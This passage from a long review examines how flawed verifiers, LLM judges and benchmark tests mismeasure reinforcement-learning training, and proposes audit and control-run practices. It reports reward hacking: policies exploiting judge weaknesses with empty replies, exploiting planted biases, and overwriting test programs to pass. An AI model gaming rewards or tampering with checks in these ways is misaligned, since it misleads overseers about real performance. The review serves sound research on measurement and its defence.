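| Training on the original tests cost little real ability | Preregistered | Gap of 0.20 percentage points on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 |
| False positives did not become a larger share of rewarded programs | Preregistered | 14.5% in the first quarter of training, 15.2% in the last |
| A check before training predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs | Preregistered | Rank correlation of 0.80 |
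| False positives did not grow in new runs of 800 steps | Preregistered | No growth detected for DeepSeek or Llama, but only the DeepSeek test was sensitive enough |
| Many false positives contained real bugs | Exploratory | 47.6% (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%) |
| Untrained models already made the same errors | Exploratory | On 9 of 11 tasks examined |
| Training on weak tests did more harm on new tasks with weak tests | Exploratory | A 1.6-point cost for Qwen, but a difference in the opposite direction for DeepSeek |

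Models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than those trained on the extra tests, but did very slightly worse on new tasks. Someone comparing the two by training reward alone would have wrongly concluded that the models trained on the original tests were much better.

Zhang reports false positives both as a share of all programs and as a share of rewarded programs. Over all five runs, the Qwen models trained on the original tests wrote 32,000 programs, of which 2,821 (8.82%) passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 59% of the programs earned a reward, so these false positives make up about 15% of the rewarded programs. One passage in the paper describes 8.82% as a share of rewarded programs, but that does not match the counts.

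Neither figure is exactly the rate of false success, because the extra tests also contain mistakes. One task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. For "Aaa" the answer is 1, but the expected result in the extra tests is 0, because the project generated its expected results from a faulty reference solution. Zhang used written rules to classify the 2,821 false positives and found real bugs in 1,342 of them, or 47.6%. By that count, false successes made up about 4% of all programs. The estimated share of false positives with real bugs was 68.8% under the first set of rules, and it fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests.

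Each group held eight programs for the same task. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that the extra tests rejected. This makes it more surprising that false positives did not become a larger share of the rewards.

To find an explanation, Zhang sampled new programs from the three untrained models, focusing on 11 tasks where false positives were persistent. On nine of these tasks, among programs that passed only the original tests, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common before training as after. Combining the three models' results in other ways gave seven or ten tasks. On the task with the most persistent false positives, the 55 programs with confirmed bugs were all different, so the models had not converged on one trick.

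### Selected or taught?

Zhang concludes that the original tests selected errors the models already made and did not teach them new ones. The evidence supports this for small models and short tasks, but an error that exists before training can still become exploitation. The phrase "reason step by" was already in 12.8% of OLMo's answers when training began, and rewarding it destroyed the model's accuracy. Unlike the errors in Zhang's results, the phrase became more common during training.

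Growth in false successes is also easy to miss with Zhang's main measure, the share of rewarded programs that were false positives. In the invented example with undetected mistakes, that share stays at one-third while false successes rise from 10% to 33% of all answers. A constant share therefore does not rule out exploitation if the model's pass rate is rising. In Zhang's longer runs with Llama, false positives as a share of all programs rose by about 0.16 percentage points per 100 steps on one estimate, but another estimate was consistent with no rise. Much of the rise came early in training, when the pass rate was also climbing.

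The number of times training rewards the same behaviour may matter more than the number of steps. A run of 6,400 programs, in groups of eight, could visit each of the 250 tasks only about three times, and the 800-step runs about six times. A wrong program that passes one task's tests usually earns nothing on the next task, so training had few chances to reinforce it. By contrast, "python" earned a reward on every sum, and Egashira and colleagues used 64 new sums at each step.

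Question-specific errors can still do harm when there are enough of them. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the earlier experiment that used a model's own wrong answers as labels, accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The loss grew gradually with the number of wrong labels.

False positives have grown quickly when the verifier was a language model with a general weakness. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with the 72-billion-parameter version as the judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer. During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and consisted of phrases that normally introduce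 a solution. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the outputs became "Thought Process:" with nothing after it.

Zhao and colleagues then measured how often judges accepted such replies. On a set of questions from many subjects, the larger Qwen model accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time and a single colon 49% of the time. If the judge rejects ordinary wrong answers, the policy earns more reward on average from "Thought process:" than from attempting any question it gets right less than about two-thirds of the time. Solutions also often begin with this phrase, so the policy only had to learn to stop after it.

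Other cases in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggest that this result was not a fluke. With another judge that gave only pass or fail verdicts, training on mathematics problems collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty answers within about 170 steps. In a medical experiment, a weak judge marked answers against lists of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers had not actually met rose from 39% to 65%, but it showed no such trend with a stronger judge. Programs that check answers can have general weaknesses too. In a logic task where the checker looked only at the predicted labels, models listed the labels one by one instead of finding the rule behind them, and the reward began to diverge from true performance at about step 250.

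These collapses began within the length of Zhang's runs, so 400 steps can be enough for exploitation to appear when the trigger works on many questions. In another experiment, models exploited six of the eight biases that researchers had planted in a judge, after 68 to 478 steps. Zhang's result is therefore good evidence that ordinary gaps in the tests for separate short tasks are hard to exploit, but weak evidence about larger models or long programming projects, where one trick might work on many tasks.

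One experiment in the survey tracked how a habit learned by imitation can turn into exploitation. Researchers first trained six models to imitate worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained a trick that fooled the tests. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning, using a test program that the models could overwrite. Within 100 steps, two of the six began using such tricks, and their real success rate collapsed. At the peak, they used tricks in 80% to 90% of attempts. The other four rarely or never used them, although they had seen the same examples.

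## Random rewards that seemed to teach

A coin toss is the limiting case of a flawed reward, because it carries no information about the answer. Its J is 0, so training should leave the model's accuracy unchanged on average. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this on a small mathematics model, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. (This is not the team that audited agent benchmarks.)

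### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps of GRPO, changing only the reward. Before training, the model answered 49.4% of the MATH-500 questions correctly.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
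| Incorrect label | Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Marking any final answer in the required way | 13.8 |

For the incorrect labels, Shao and colleagues kept only the training questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. Correct answers to these questions were never rewarded, so J was negative. A negative J had destroyed a model's programming ability in the experiment by Rad and colleagues, but here accuracy rose. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many wrong labels were close to the right answer, so much of the reasoning behind them was sound. The model also had to complete a solution and state its answer in a readable form to match any label.

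Accuracy also rose by 15 to 20 points when each answer had a 70%, 30% or even 0.1% chance of a reward instead of 50%. At 0.1%, only about one of the 64 groups of answers in each step contained a reward. When the chance was zero, the model did not change.

Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the random and incorrect rewards. Shao and colleagues also repeated Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote method on ten models and found that, with few exceptions, it helped only the Qwen models. This matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used a Qwen model.

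### Why the updates should cancel

GRPO encourages answers with above-average rewards and discourages those with below-average rewards, so random rewards did not help simply because the model was often right and many of the rewarded answers were correct. If 12 of 16 answers are correct and a fair coin decides the rewards, GRPO encourages six of the correct answers and discourages the other six, on average.

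In its simplest form, an answer y with advantage A changes the model's parameters in proportion to A·∇log π(y), where ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely. A random reward makes A independent of y, so the average update is

E[A·∇log π(y)] = E[A]·E[∇log π(y)] = 0.

The expected advantage, E[A], is zero because the advantages in a group add up to zero and every answer is equally likely to get a high one.

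Even with an average of zero, the model can drift, just as someone who tosses a coin before each step to decide whether to go left or right usually ends up some distance from the start. A single training run could therefore gain or lose accuracy by luck. But Shao and colleagues saw gains in several runs with different random seeds, so they looked for a cause that the simple formula leaves out.

### Clipping and old habits

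Their explanation is clipping, a limit that GRPO places on the size of each change. They sampled 1,024 answers at a time and used them for eight successive updates. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. For each token, the algorithm therefore calculates

R = probability under the updated model ÷ probability under the model that wrote the answer.

The limit here was 0.2, so a positive advantage has no effect once R exceeds 1.2, and a negative one has none once R falls below 0.8. Random rewards push equally in both directions, so removing one of those pushes leaves a bias.

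| R | Push up from positive advantages | Push down from negative advantages | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Active | Cut off | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Active | Active | None |
| Above 1.2 | Cut off | Active | Down |

This bias pulls a token back towards its old probability, but its effect depends on what that probability was. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 before the bias pushed it down, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up. A token that starts at 0.02 is pushed down once it passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that the model's common choices therefore gain at the expense of its rare ones, whether or not they lead to correct answers.

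Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in the middle of 65% of its answers and then wrote down what the code would print, although it could not run it. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. (Shao and colleagues also give 29% and 35% for the latter figure, but only 28% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If both kinds of answer had kept their original accuracy, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

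Two further experiments suggest that writing code helped cause the improvement. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, its accuracy rose by 15 points, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6. They also trained models with a reward for any answer containing the word "python". This improved Qwen's mathematics because the word came with a method that usually worked, whereas a verifier that accepted the same word had ruined two models' arithmetic in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues.

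Code cannot fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to answers without code, the gain disappeared. But when they restricted the incorrect-label reward in the same way, the MATH-500 gain remained. Rewarding answers just for avoiding heavy repetition also helped.

Shao and colleagues tested the role of clipping by switching it off in three ways. Random rewards then produced no reliable improvement, although some runs still improved by chance. They proposed clipping as a hypothesis in the first version of the paper and presented it as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

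### Answers the model may have memorised

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test during its original training, a form of data leakage. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.60% of the problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. One problem asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, without the number 2²⁴, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the question and correctly answered 7.

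The May 2025 version of LiveMathBench came out after the Qwen models, and neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor Llama completed any of its problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text. This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, but it does not show that memorisation caused the gain from random rewards.

Wu and colleagues needed problems that the model could not have memorised, so they generated long arithmetic expressions at random, trained Qwen on 700 of them and kept 300 for testing. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, and the model's average score passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly ruined performance.

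The comparison has two weaknesses. Exact matches were so rare that Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses in the correct-reward condition. An answer of 10.1 when the true value was 10 would have earned 0.945, whereas the random reward was still 0 or 1. Long sums also differ from MATH-500 in ways other than novelty, and the model may have had no equally useful behaviour for clipping to amplify.

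Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours probable tokens but think it amplified memorised answers rather than a way of reasoning. They also found that the prompt format had made the untrained model look worse than it was. Its MATH-500 score dropped sharply when they used the official chat template, and much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the team that ran the random-reward experiment, reports that a different prompt improved on Qwen's default prompt by 19.4% without any training.

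### Gains in strong models

In a third account, *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject clipping as the source of the gain. They repeated the random-reward training with nearly the same settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it, the opposite of the earlier result.

They also calculate that the part of the update removed by clipping is at least 17 times smaller than the ordinary part. That argument is weaker than their experiment because it compares the sizes of the two parts, not their averages. The clipped part could add up over many updates while the ordinary part cancels out. A small push that always went the same way would catch up with random pushes 17 times its size after roughly 17², or 289, updates, and the original training made about 2,400.

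Chen and colleagues propose that strong models are more likely to benefit from random rewards. When they trained a Llama model distilled from the reasoning model R1 on random rewards without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed at around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, although Shao and colleagues had seen it improve slowly.

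Their theory considers a group of G answers, of which n are correct. Accurate rewards give the correct answers a combined push of n(G − n) ÷ G, measured as their rewards minus the group average. Random rewards lose all of this push on average, which leaves nothing to make the model better. In a group of 16, the average loss is 4 when eight answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model loses less and its results fluctuate less. The theory therefore explains why a strong model's accuracy might stay steady, but not why it would rise.

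The results for Llama do not rule out memorisation either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama model and its teacher model show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

### Looking inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for memorised answers in the model's internal calculations. They treated questions that the model got wrong before training with spurious rewards and right afterwards as probable cases of memorisation. They traced the retrieval of the answers mainly to layers 18 to 20 of the stack of layers that the model uses to process text.

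They then restored parts of those layers to their state before training. Accuracy on the suspected MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on the newer LiveMathBench questions stayed at 70%. The untrained model had scored 78% on the suspected questions in this test, so restoring the layers removed 12 of the 20 points gained from training.

A more selective test weakened 50 artificial neurons in layer 19 only when a detector found signs of memorisation. It reversed 19 of 128 improvements on MATH-500 and changed no results on LiveMathBench or AIME 2025. These results support memorisation as one cause of the gain, but the other 109 improvements remained.

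Yan and colleagues chose the questions in a partly circular way. If the model learned to solve a question by writing code, its answer would also change from wrong to right, and they would have counted the question as memorised. Another of their signs of memorisation was that models grew more confident in the answers while predicting the full text less well. That sign came from models trained on incorrect labels, so it may not apply to random rewards.

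The first two explanations are compatible, since clipping could amplify both code and memorised answers. The sharper conflict is over clipping, because two teams ran almost the same experiment and got opposite results. They used different software and prompts, and this model's score is very sensitive to its prompt. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. Gupta and Joshi regard the mechanism as an open question.

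### Pigeons fed by the clock

Psychologists had a similar dispute about animals. In his 1948 paper *"Superstition" in the Pigeon*, B. F. Skinner described hungry pigeons in cages where a feeder offered food at regular intervals whatever the birds did. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct habit. One turned anticlockwise between feedings, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner's explanation was that a bird happened to be doing something when the food arrived and then did it more often, which made another coincidence more likely.

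John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and offered a different interpretation in 1971. They recorded the birds' behaviour throughout the interval between feedings. The birds did various things early in the interval, but nearly all of them developed a habit of pecking as the next feeding approached. If the habits had formed by coincidence, different birds should have been doing different things at that point. Pecking also replaced other behaviour that had coincided with food earlier in the experiment. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that regular feeding brought out behaviour that pigeons already had for dealing with food.

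Skinner's account resembles a model drifting by chance, while the later one resembles training that amplifies an existing habit. The parallel is loose, because Skinner's pigeons were fed every time, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing when every answer earns the same reward. But in both cases, behaviour changed in an orderly way even though the reward did not depend on it. So a rising score after training is not enough to show that the model learned from the information in the reward.

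### Control runs

Researchers can test that claim by repeating the training with the information removed. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a routine check. Each comparison below tests for a different source of improvement.

| Comparison | Source of improvement it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Random rewards, with the same model and settings | The training procedure itself |
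| Rewards for format alone | Better presentation of answers |
| The untrained model with a better prompt or worked examples | Ability the model already had |
| A test written after the model's training data | Memorised answers |
| A different family of models | A habit peculiar to one family |
| Several runs with different random seeds | Luck |

Comparing the trained model with the untrained one takes the least work. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original when the original is given a few worked examples.

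For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points on MATH-500 and by 5.1 on AIME 2024. These differences estimate the answer key's contribution better than the full gains from correct rewards, 29.1 and 15.3 points, but they are not exact, because the two rewards may improve the model in different ways. With correct rewards, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

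## Principles for measurement design

A control run with random rewards can show that a model's gain owed little to the reward, but only after the training is done. Designers can find many faults earlier and more cheaply by testing the metric itself. Seven principles cover most of these faults.

### State the ability and what counts as failure

Zhu and colleagues turned their audit of agent benchmarks into a set of guidelines, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its logic is a chain with two links:

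the agent has the ability ⇔ the agent completes the task ⇔ the agent gets credit.

In the checklist, task validity is the link between an agent's ability and its completion of a task, and outcome validity is the link between completion and the score. Task validity fails when a leaked answer lets an agent complete a task without the ability, or when a broken website stops an agent that has it. Outcome validity fails when a weak test gives credit for unfinished work or a narrow one withholds credit from finished work. The third part of the checklist, reporting, covers faults that designers cannot remove. Designers should publish the statistical uncertainty, the scores of simple baselines and an estimate of how much these faults affect the results. None of the ten benchmarks in the audit met every reporting item.

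Zhu and colleagues tried the checklist on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. For one type of task, the scoring program gave credit if the text of a certain command appeared in a database's log. But the log could include commands that the database never executed, so an agent could get credit without completing the task. This error had inflated measured performance by 32.5%. Trial runs also kept passing a second type of task, which led the researchers to suspect the scoring and find another fault. The benchmark gave credit for any contact with a particular server, which agents could reach without doing the task. Closing this unintended route lowered success rates by 10%. This single case shows that the checklist can help find real faults, but not how many it misses.

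The chain is useful only if the designer has written down which ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Time limits are easy to overlook. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. With the normal time limit, GPT-5.4 scored 20 points higher with one set of supporting software than with another, but a longer limit closed the gap. The gap was an error if the benchmark claims to measure whether an agent can solve the tasks, but not if it claims to measure how fast the agent solves them.

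Stating what a benchmark measures is quick, but making the tests match that claim can take months. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised a benchmark of 731 programming tasks, requiring the instructions to state every behaviour that the hidden tests check without revealing how the original programmer implemented it. In 141 tasks, the main defect was a requirement missing from the instructions. In one of them, two agents followed the instructions and reported a program's name as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample".

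### Start with policies whose results are predictable

A policy that does nothing should fail every task that requires action. A do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, and running one before release would have exposed the fault. A random policy shows how much credit guessing can earn. A known-correct policy should pass everything, so any task it fails has a broken test or environment. Dan and colleagues confirmed that the original repair passed and an empty one failed on each of the 642 tasks they kept. If a correct solution already exists, these checks require only computing time.

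Testing a metric on outputs with known errors can show which mistakes it accepts. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and spoiled them in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows. This produced 780 wrong outputs without a language model. The scoring programs for 35 tasks rejected every output that was clearly wrong. Four others accepted outputs with errors beyond the stated precision. The last accepted tables with missing results because it checked only the number of rows and the smallest value.

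Designers can check a numerical reward function by comparing the totals it gives to imagined outcomes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this with reward functions from published research on self-driving cars, comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions they could evaluate gave the crash a higher total. This happens when points for progress outweigh the penalty for a collision.

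A reward can rank those two outcomes correctly and still tolerate too much risk. Let G be the total reward for a trip. The reward is indifferent between parking and driving when the probability p of a successful trip satisfies

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

Suppose parking earns 0, a successful trip earns 100 and a crash earns −900. Then p is 0.9, so the reward favours driving as long as the car completes more than nine trips per crash. If each trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 95 km. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have accepted a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

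These comparisons are two of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Failing one of the first four reveals a fault, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a method, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of a result |
| Preference order | The reward ranks an outcome above one that people agree is better |
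| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would |
| Learnable loophole | Trained policies repeatedly do something undesirable that the reward encourages |
| Missing attribute | The reward ignores a result that matters, such as passenger comfort |
| Redundant attribute | The reward counts the same result twice, as when it penalises both collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until one learning algorithm behaves well |
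| Incomplete description | A publication omits details such as when a trip ends |

All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. A reward tuned this way may work only with the algorithm and length of training the team used. Knox and colleagues also object to the term "specification gaming", because it implies that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

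The first three checks need only arithmetic and some agreement about which outcomes are better. Designers may resist the result because a car that faces a realistic crash penalty from the start might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the true reward fixed and adding a separate, temporary adjustment that makes the crash penalty small at first and raises it to its true value as the driving improves.

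### Measure both kinds of error on the policy's own outputs

A verifier's error rates depend on whose answers it judges, so designers should have someone check random samples of the policy's answers, both those the verifier passed and those it rejected.

The sample has to be larger than many people expect. Suppose an auditor checks 100 random passes and finds that all are genuine. If a share f of all passes were false, the chance of this result would be (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

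f = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

If an audit of 100 passes finds no false ones, up to about 3% of all passes could still be false, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

| Verdicts checked, with no errors found | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Dong and colleagues found no errors in 24 WorkArena runs, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 12%. In a sample of 100, the upper limit would be 3% with no false passes and 4.7% with one.

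The 3% is the share of passes that are false, which can be much lower than the verifier's false-positive rate, the share of failures that it passes. Suppose the verifier passes 90% of a strong model's attempts and every rejection is correct. If 3% of the passes are false, they make up 2.7% of all attempts. Adding the 10% that were rejected gives a true failure rate of 12.7%, so the verifier passes 21% of the model's failures (2.7 ÷ 12.7). Finding few false passes from a strong model is therefore weak evidence that the verifier would catch a weaker model's mistakes.

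Checking passes mainly requires expert time. In the revision of SWE-Bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 tasks that automated audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. At that pace, checking 300 passes would take about 600 hours.

### Keep the standard independent of what it judges

An independent standard prevents circular metrics. Dan and colleagues tested each repaired instruction by giving it to a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution. They kept the instruction only if this engineer's program passed the hidden tests. A pass meant that the instruction contained enough information to solve the task and that the tests accepted at least one program written independently of the original solution. This method requires someone to solve every repaired task again.

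If a program can settle a question, running it is safer than asking a language model. Rajan had a model judge whether newly written tests would catch particular wrong repairs. Of the 61 positive judgments that Rajan could check by running the tests, 30 were wrong. The earlier experiments with a proof checker suggest that even occasional verification from outside the model can help.

When people or models must judge the results, designers should measure how far the judges agree beyond chance. If 90% of runs fail, a judge that always answers "fail" agrees with an accurate person 90% of the time but gives no information about which runs succeeded. This judge would score 0 on a chance-corrected statistic, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) found no such statistic in 26 of 55 papers on agent evaluation. It also cites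 a study in which two human annotators agreed at 0.835, while a program that searched answers for a given text agreed with each of them at only 0.049.

Caban recommends a minimum agreement of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for decisions about releasing a system. These thresholds are conventions and proposals, and no experiment shows that decisions improve above them. High agreement also does not prove independence.

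### Record who made each label, and when

Designers should note each label's date, its source and what the labeller knew, then compare these with the information available to the system. In the sepsis studies, this comparison showed that many of the model's predictions came after doctors had acted. In programming benchmarks, it can show that the answer was online before the test began.

Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it passed. With access to the code-hosting site GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks, about a third fewer. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since agents do not always pass the same tasks twice.

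Labels can also go out of date. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, and in 12 of them a website, software package or other outside resource had changed since release. Language models that reviewed the tasks often disagreed about which ones had changed. Rerunning the known-correct solution was more reliable, because a solution that used to pass and now fails points to a change in the task. Freezing every resource prevents such changes but makes the test less like real work.

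### Keep one measure out of training

A measure that never affects training can reveal when the reward rises without real success. New tasks revealed this in Zhang's models trained on weak tests. Gupta and Joshi recommend publishing a trusted measure of success beside the training reward. Knox and colleagues advise separating the true reward from any extra rewards that help the policy learn. Of the papers they examined closely, eight used such extra rewards, and none of the eight separated them from the true reward.

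A team has to keep the second measure out of model selection as well as training. If it saves 50 versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on this measure, that score is inflated for the same reason as the top applicant's mark. The team would need a third measure, or fresh questions, to estimate how well the released version really performs.

The check on a policy should also differ in kind from the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained policies against one model judge and checked them with another, more trusted one. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the policies learned to write answers that fooled the trusted judge too. A person or a program that runs the output is less likely to share a model judge's weaknesses. Such checks are expensive, so samples tend to be small. If half of 200 audited answers are correct, the 95%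 margin of error is about seven points either way, which is small enough to detect a sharp drop in accuracy but not a gradual decline.

### Audit again as the policy improves

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated audits and tests for exploits before its release, but within months it had more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks. Stronger agents had found valid solutions that the tests rejected, and the surrounding software had changed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in CORE-Bench Hard, where some faults appeared only once agents could solve most tasks.

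Buchanan and colleagues repaired the 28 tasks and tested 19 agents on both versions. Some scores rose by more than 10 points, and agents moved by up to three places in the ranking, but the overall order stayed almost the same (rank correlation 0.958). The two weakest agents scored lower after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solved hard tasks.

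After each repair to a benchmark, designers should check that the fault is gone and that an honest solution still works, as Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They found in case studies that closing one route to protected information could leave another open.

Rajan examined SWE-Bench Pro V2 after its 404-hour revision and found that 23 of 100 sampled tasks still accepted at least one wrong repair. A language model had written those repairs to pass the tests, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary attempts pass with a wrong repair. On another programming benchmark, DeepSWE, wrong repairs written the same way passed on 9 of 112 tasks. But among 1,344 passing repairs from the five highest-scoring models that Rajan could check, reviews confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. That is a minimum, because the review counted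 only clear violations of stated requirements. A designer who wants to know how misleading a leaderboard is should start with the share of passing repairs from ordinary attempts that are wrong.

Repeated audits cost money, and each repair makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Evaluators can limit the comparison problem by publishing a version number with every score and rerunning a few older systems on the new version.

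### Checking and reporting scores

Most people who use a benchmark did not build it and have only the published score. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, propose four checks on a result that someone has already recorded:

1. Run the scoring program again on the saved output.
2. Trace the values in the answer to a calculation or a source.
3. Compare the agent's claim of success with the new score.
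4. Run the agent five times and see whether the result changes.

On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) survived all four. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) did.

These are not rates of real success, because an agent that genuinely solves a task in three of five attempts fails the fourth check even though its recorded pass was deserved. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of the 180 passes failed for this reason. The fourth check is also unreliable. One model's results changed on 25% of 87 tasks in one set of runs, but on 46% of 50 tasks drawn from the same group in another. When Sediqin and colleagues planted correct answers with no calculation behind them, the second check caught 36 of 38, but it caught only 2 of 45 when a program had written the planted answer. The four results are more informative separately than as a single verdict.

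Caban proposes an overall limit on how valid an evaluation can be. The first factor, V₁, measures how well the tasks represent the ability, V₂ how closely simulated users resemble real ones, and V₃ how reliable the scoring is:

V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the limit is 0.42. Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a proved theorem, and it assumes the three kinds of failure are independent. Suppose each stage spoils a share of the tasks. If the spoiled tasks overlap as much as possible, 70% of tasks remain valid, and if they don't overlap at all, 25% do, so the product can be too low or too high. Caban could not estimate V₃ for any of the five benchmark set-ups in the paper. The formula is a good reason to examine every stage, but its result is too uncertain to publish as a measurement.

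For research on training, Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol. Its main items are:

- the verifier's version and settings, and separately those of the program that produced the final scores;
- false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training;
- a trusted reward beside the training reward, with results from several random seeds;
- more than one family of models, and a test written after their training data;
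- comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone.

Each item in the protocol responds to a problem in earlier studies, but nobody has tested whether the protocol as a whole leads to more reliable conclusions. The last item alone triples the number of training runs, so small teams may have to choose which items to follow. Measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs requires only an audited sample, and without those rates readers cannot tell what kind of noise the policy faced.

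### When stricter tests reject correct work

Adding tests can stop wrong programs from passing, but bad tests also reject correct programs. Rajan had a language model write tests to catch known wrong repairs. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct repair. Some of these checked for code in the wrong place, and one required the opposite of what the function's documentation described.

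Running every new test on a correct solution removes tests that wrongly reject it, but a test that accepts the correct repair may also accept the wrong one. After this filter, the model judge approved 42 tests whose effect Rajan could check, and 16 of them did not catch the wrong repair. Gupta and Joshi cite an early version of the audit as having repaired 9 of 11 tasks. When Rajan later ran the tests, at most two of the eight tasks that actually needed repair had been fixed. A file mix-up that gave the model the wrong examples in some runs contributed to this result.

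A known-correct program should pass a new test, and a known-wrong program should fail it. Using both requirements, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong repairs in a public training set.

A single correct program is still a narrow standard for checking tests, because a test may require details that only that program has. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. Its developers found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them. The figure is a count of affected tasks, not of correct repairs that the tests rejected. Adding a second solution by someone who has not seen the first, as in SWE-Bench Pro V2, gives better protection. Dan and colleagues never changed a hidden test to match an instruction, and they usually discarded a task if its tests were at fault. This avoided new errors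 but contributed to the loss of 89 tasks, 12% of the benchmark.

### Whether a better metric improves the model

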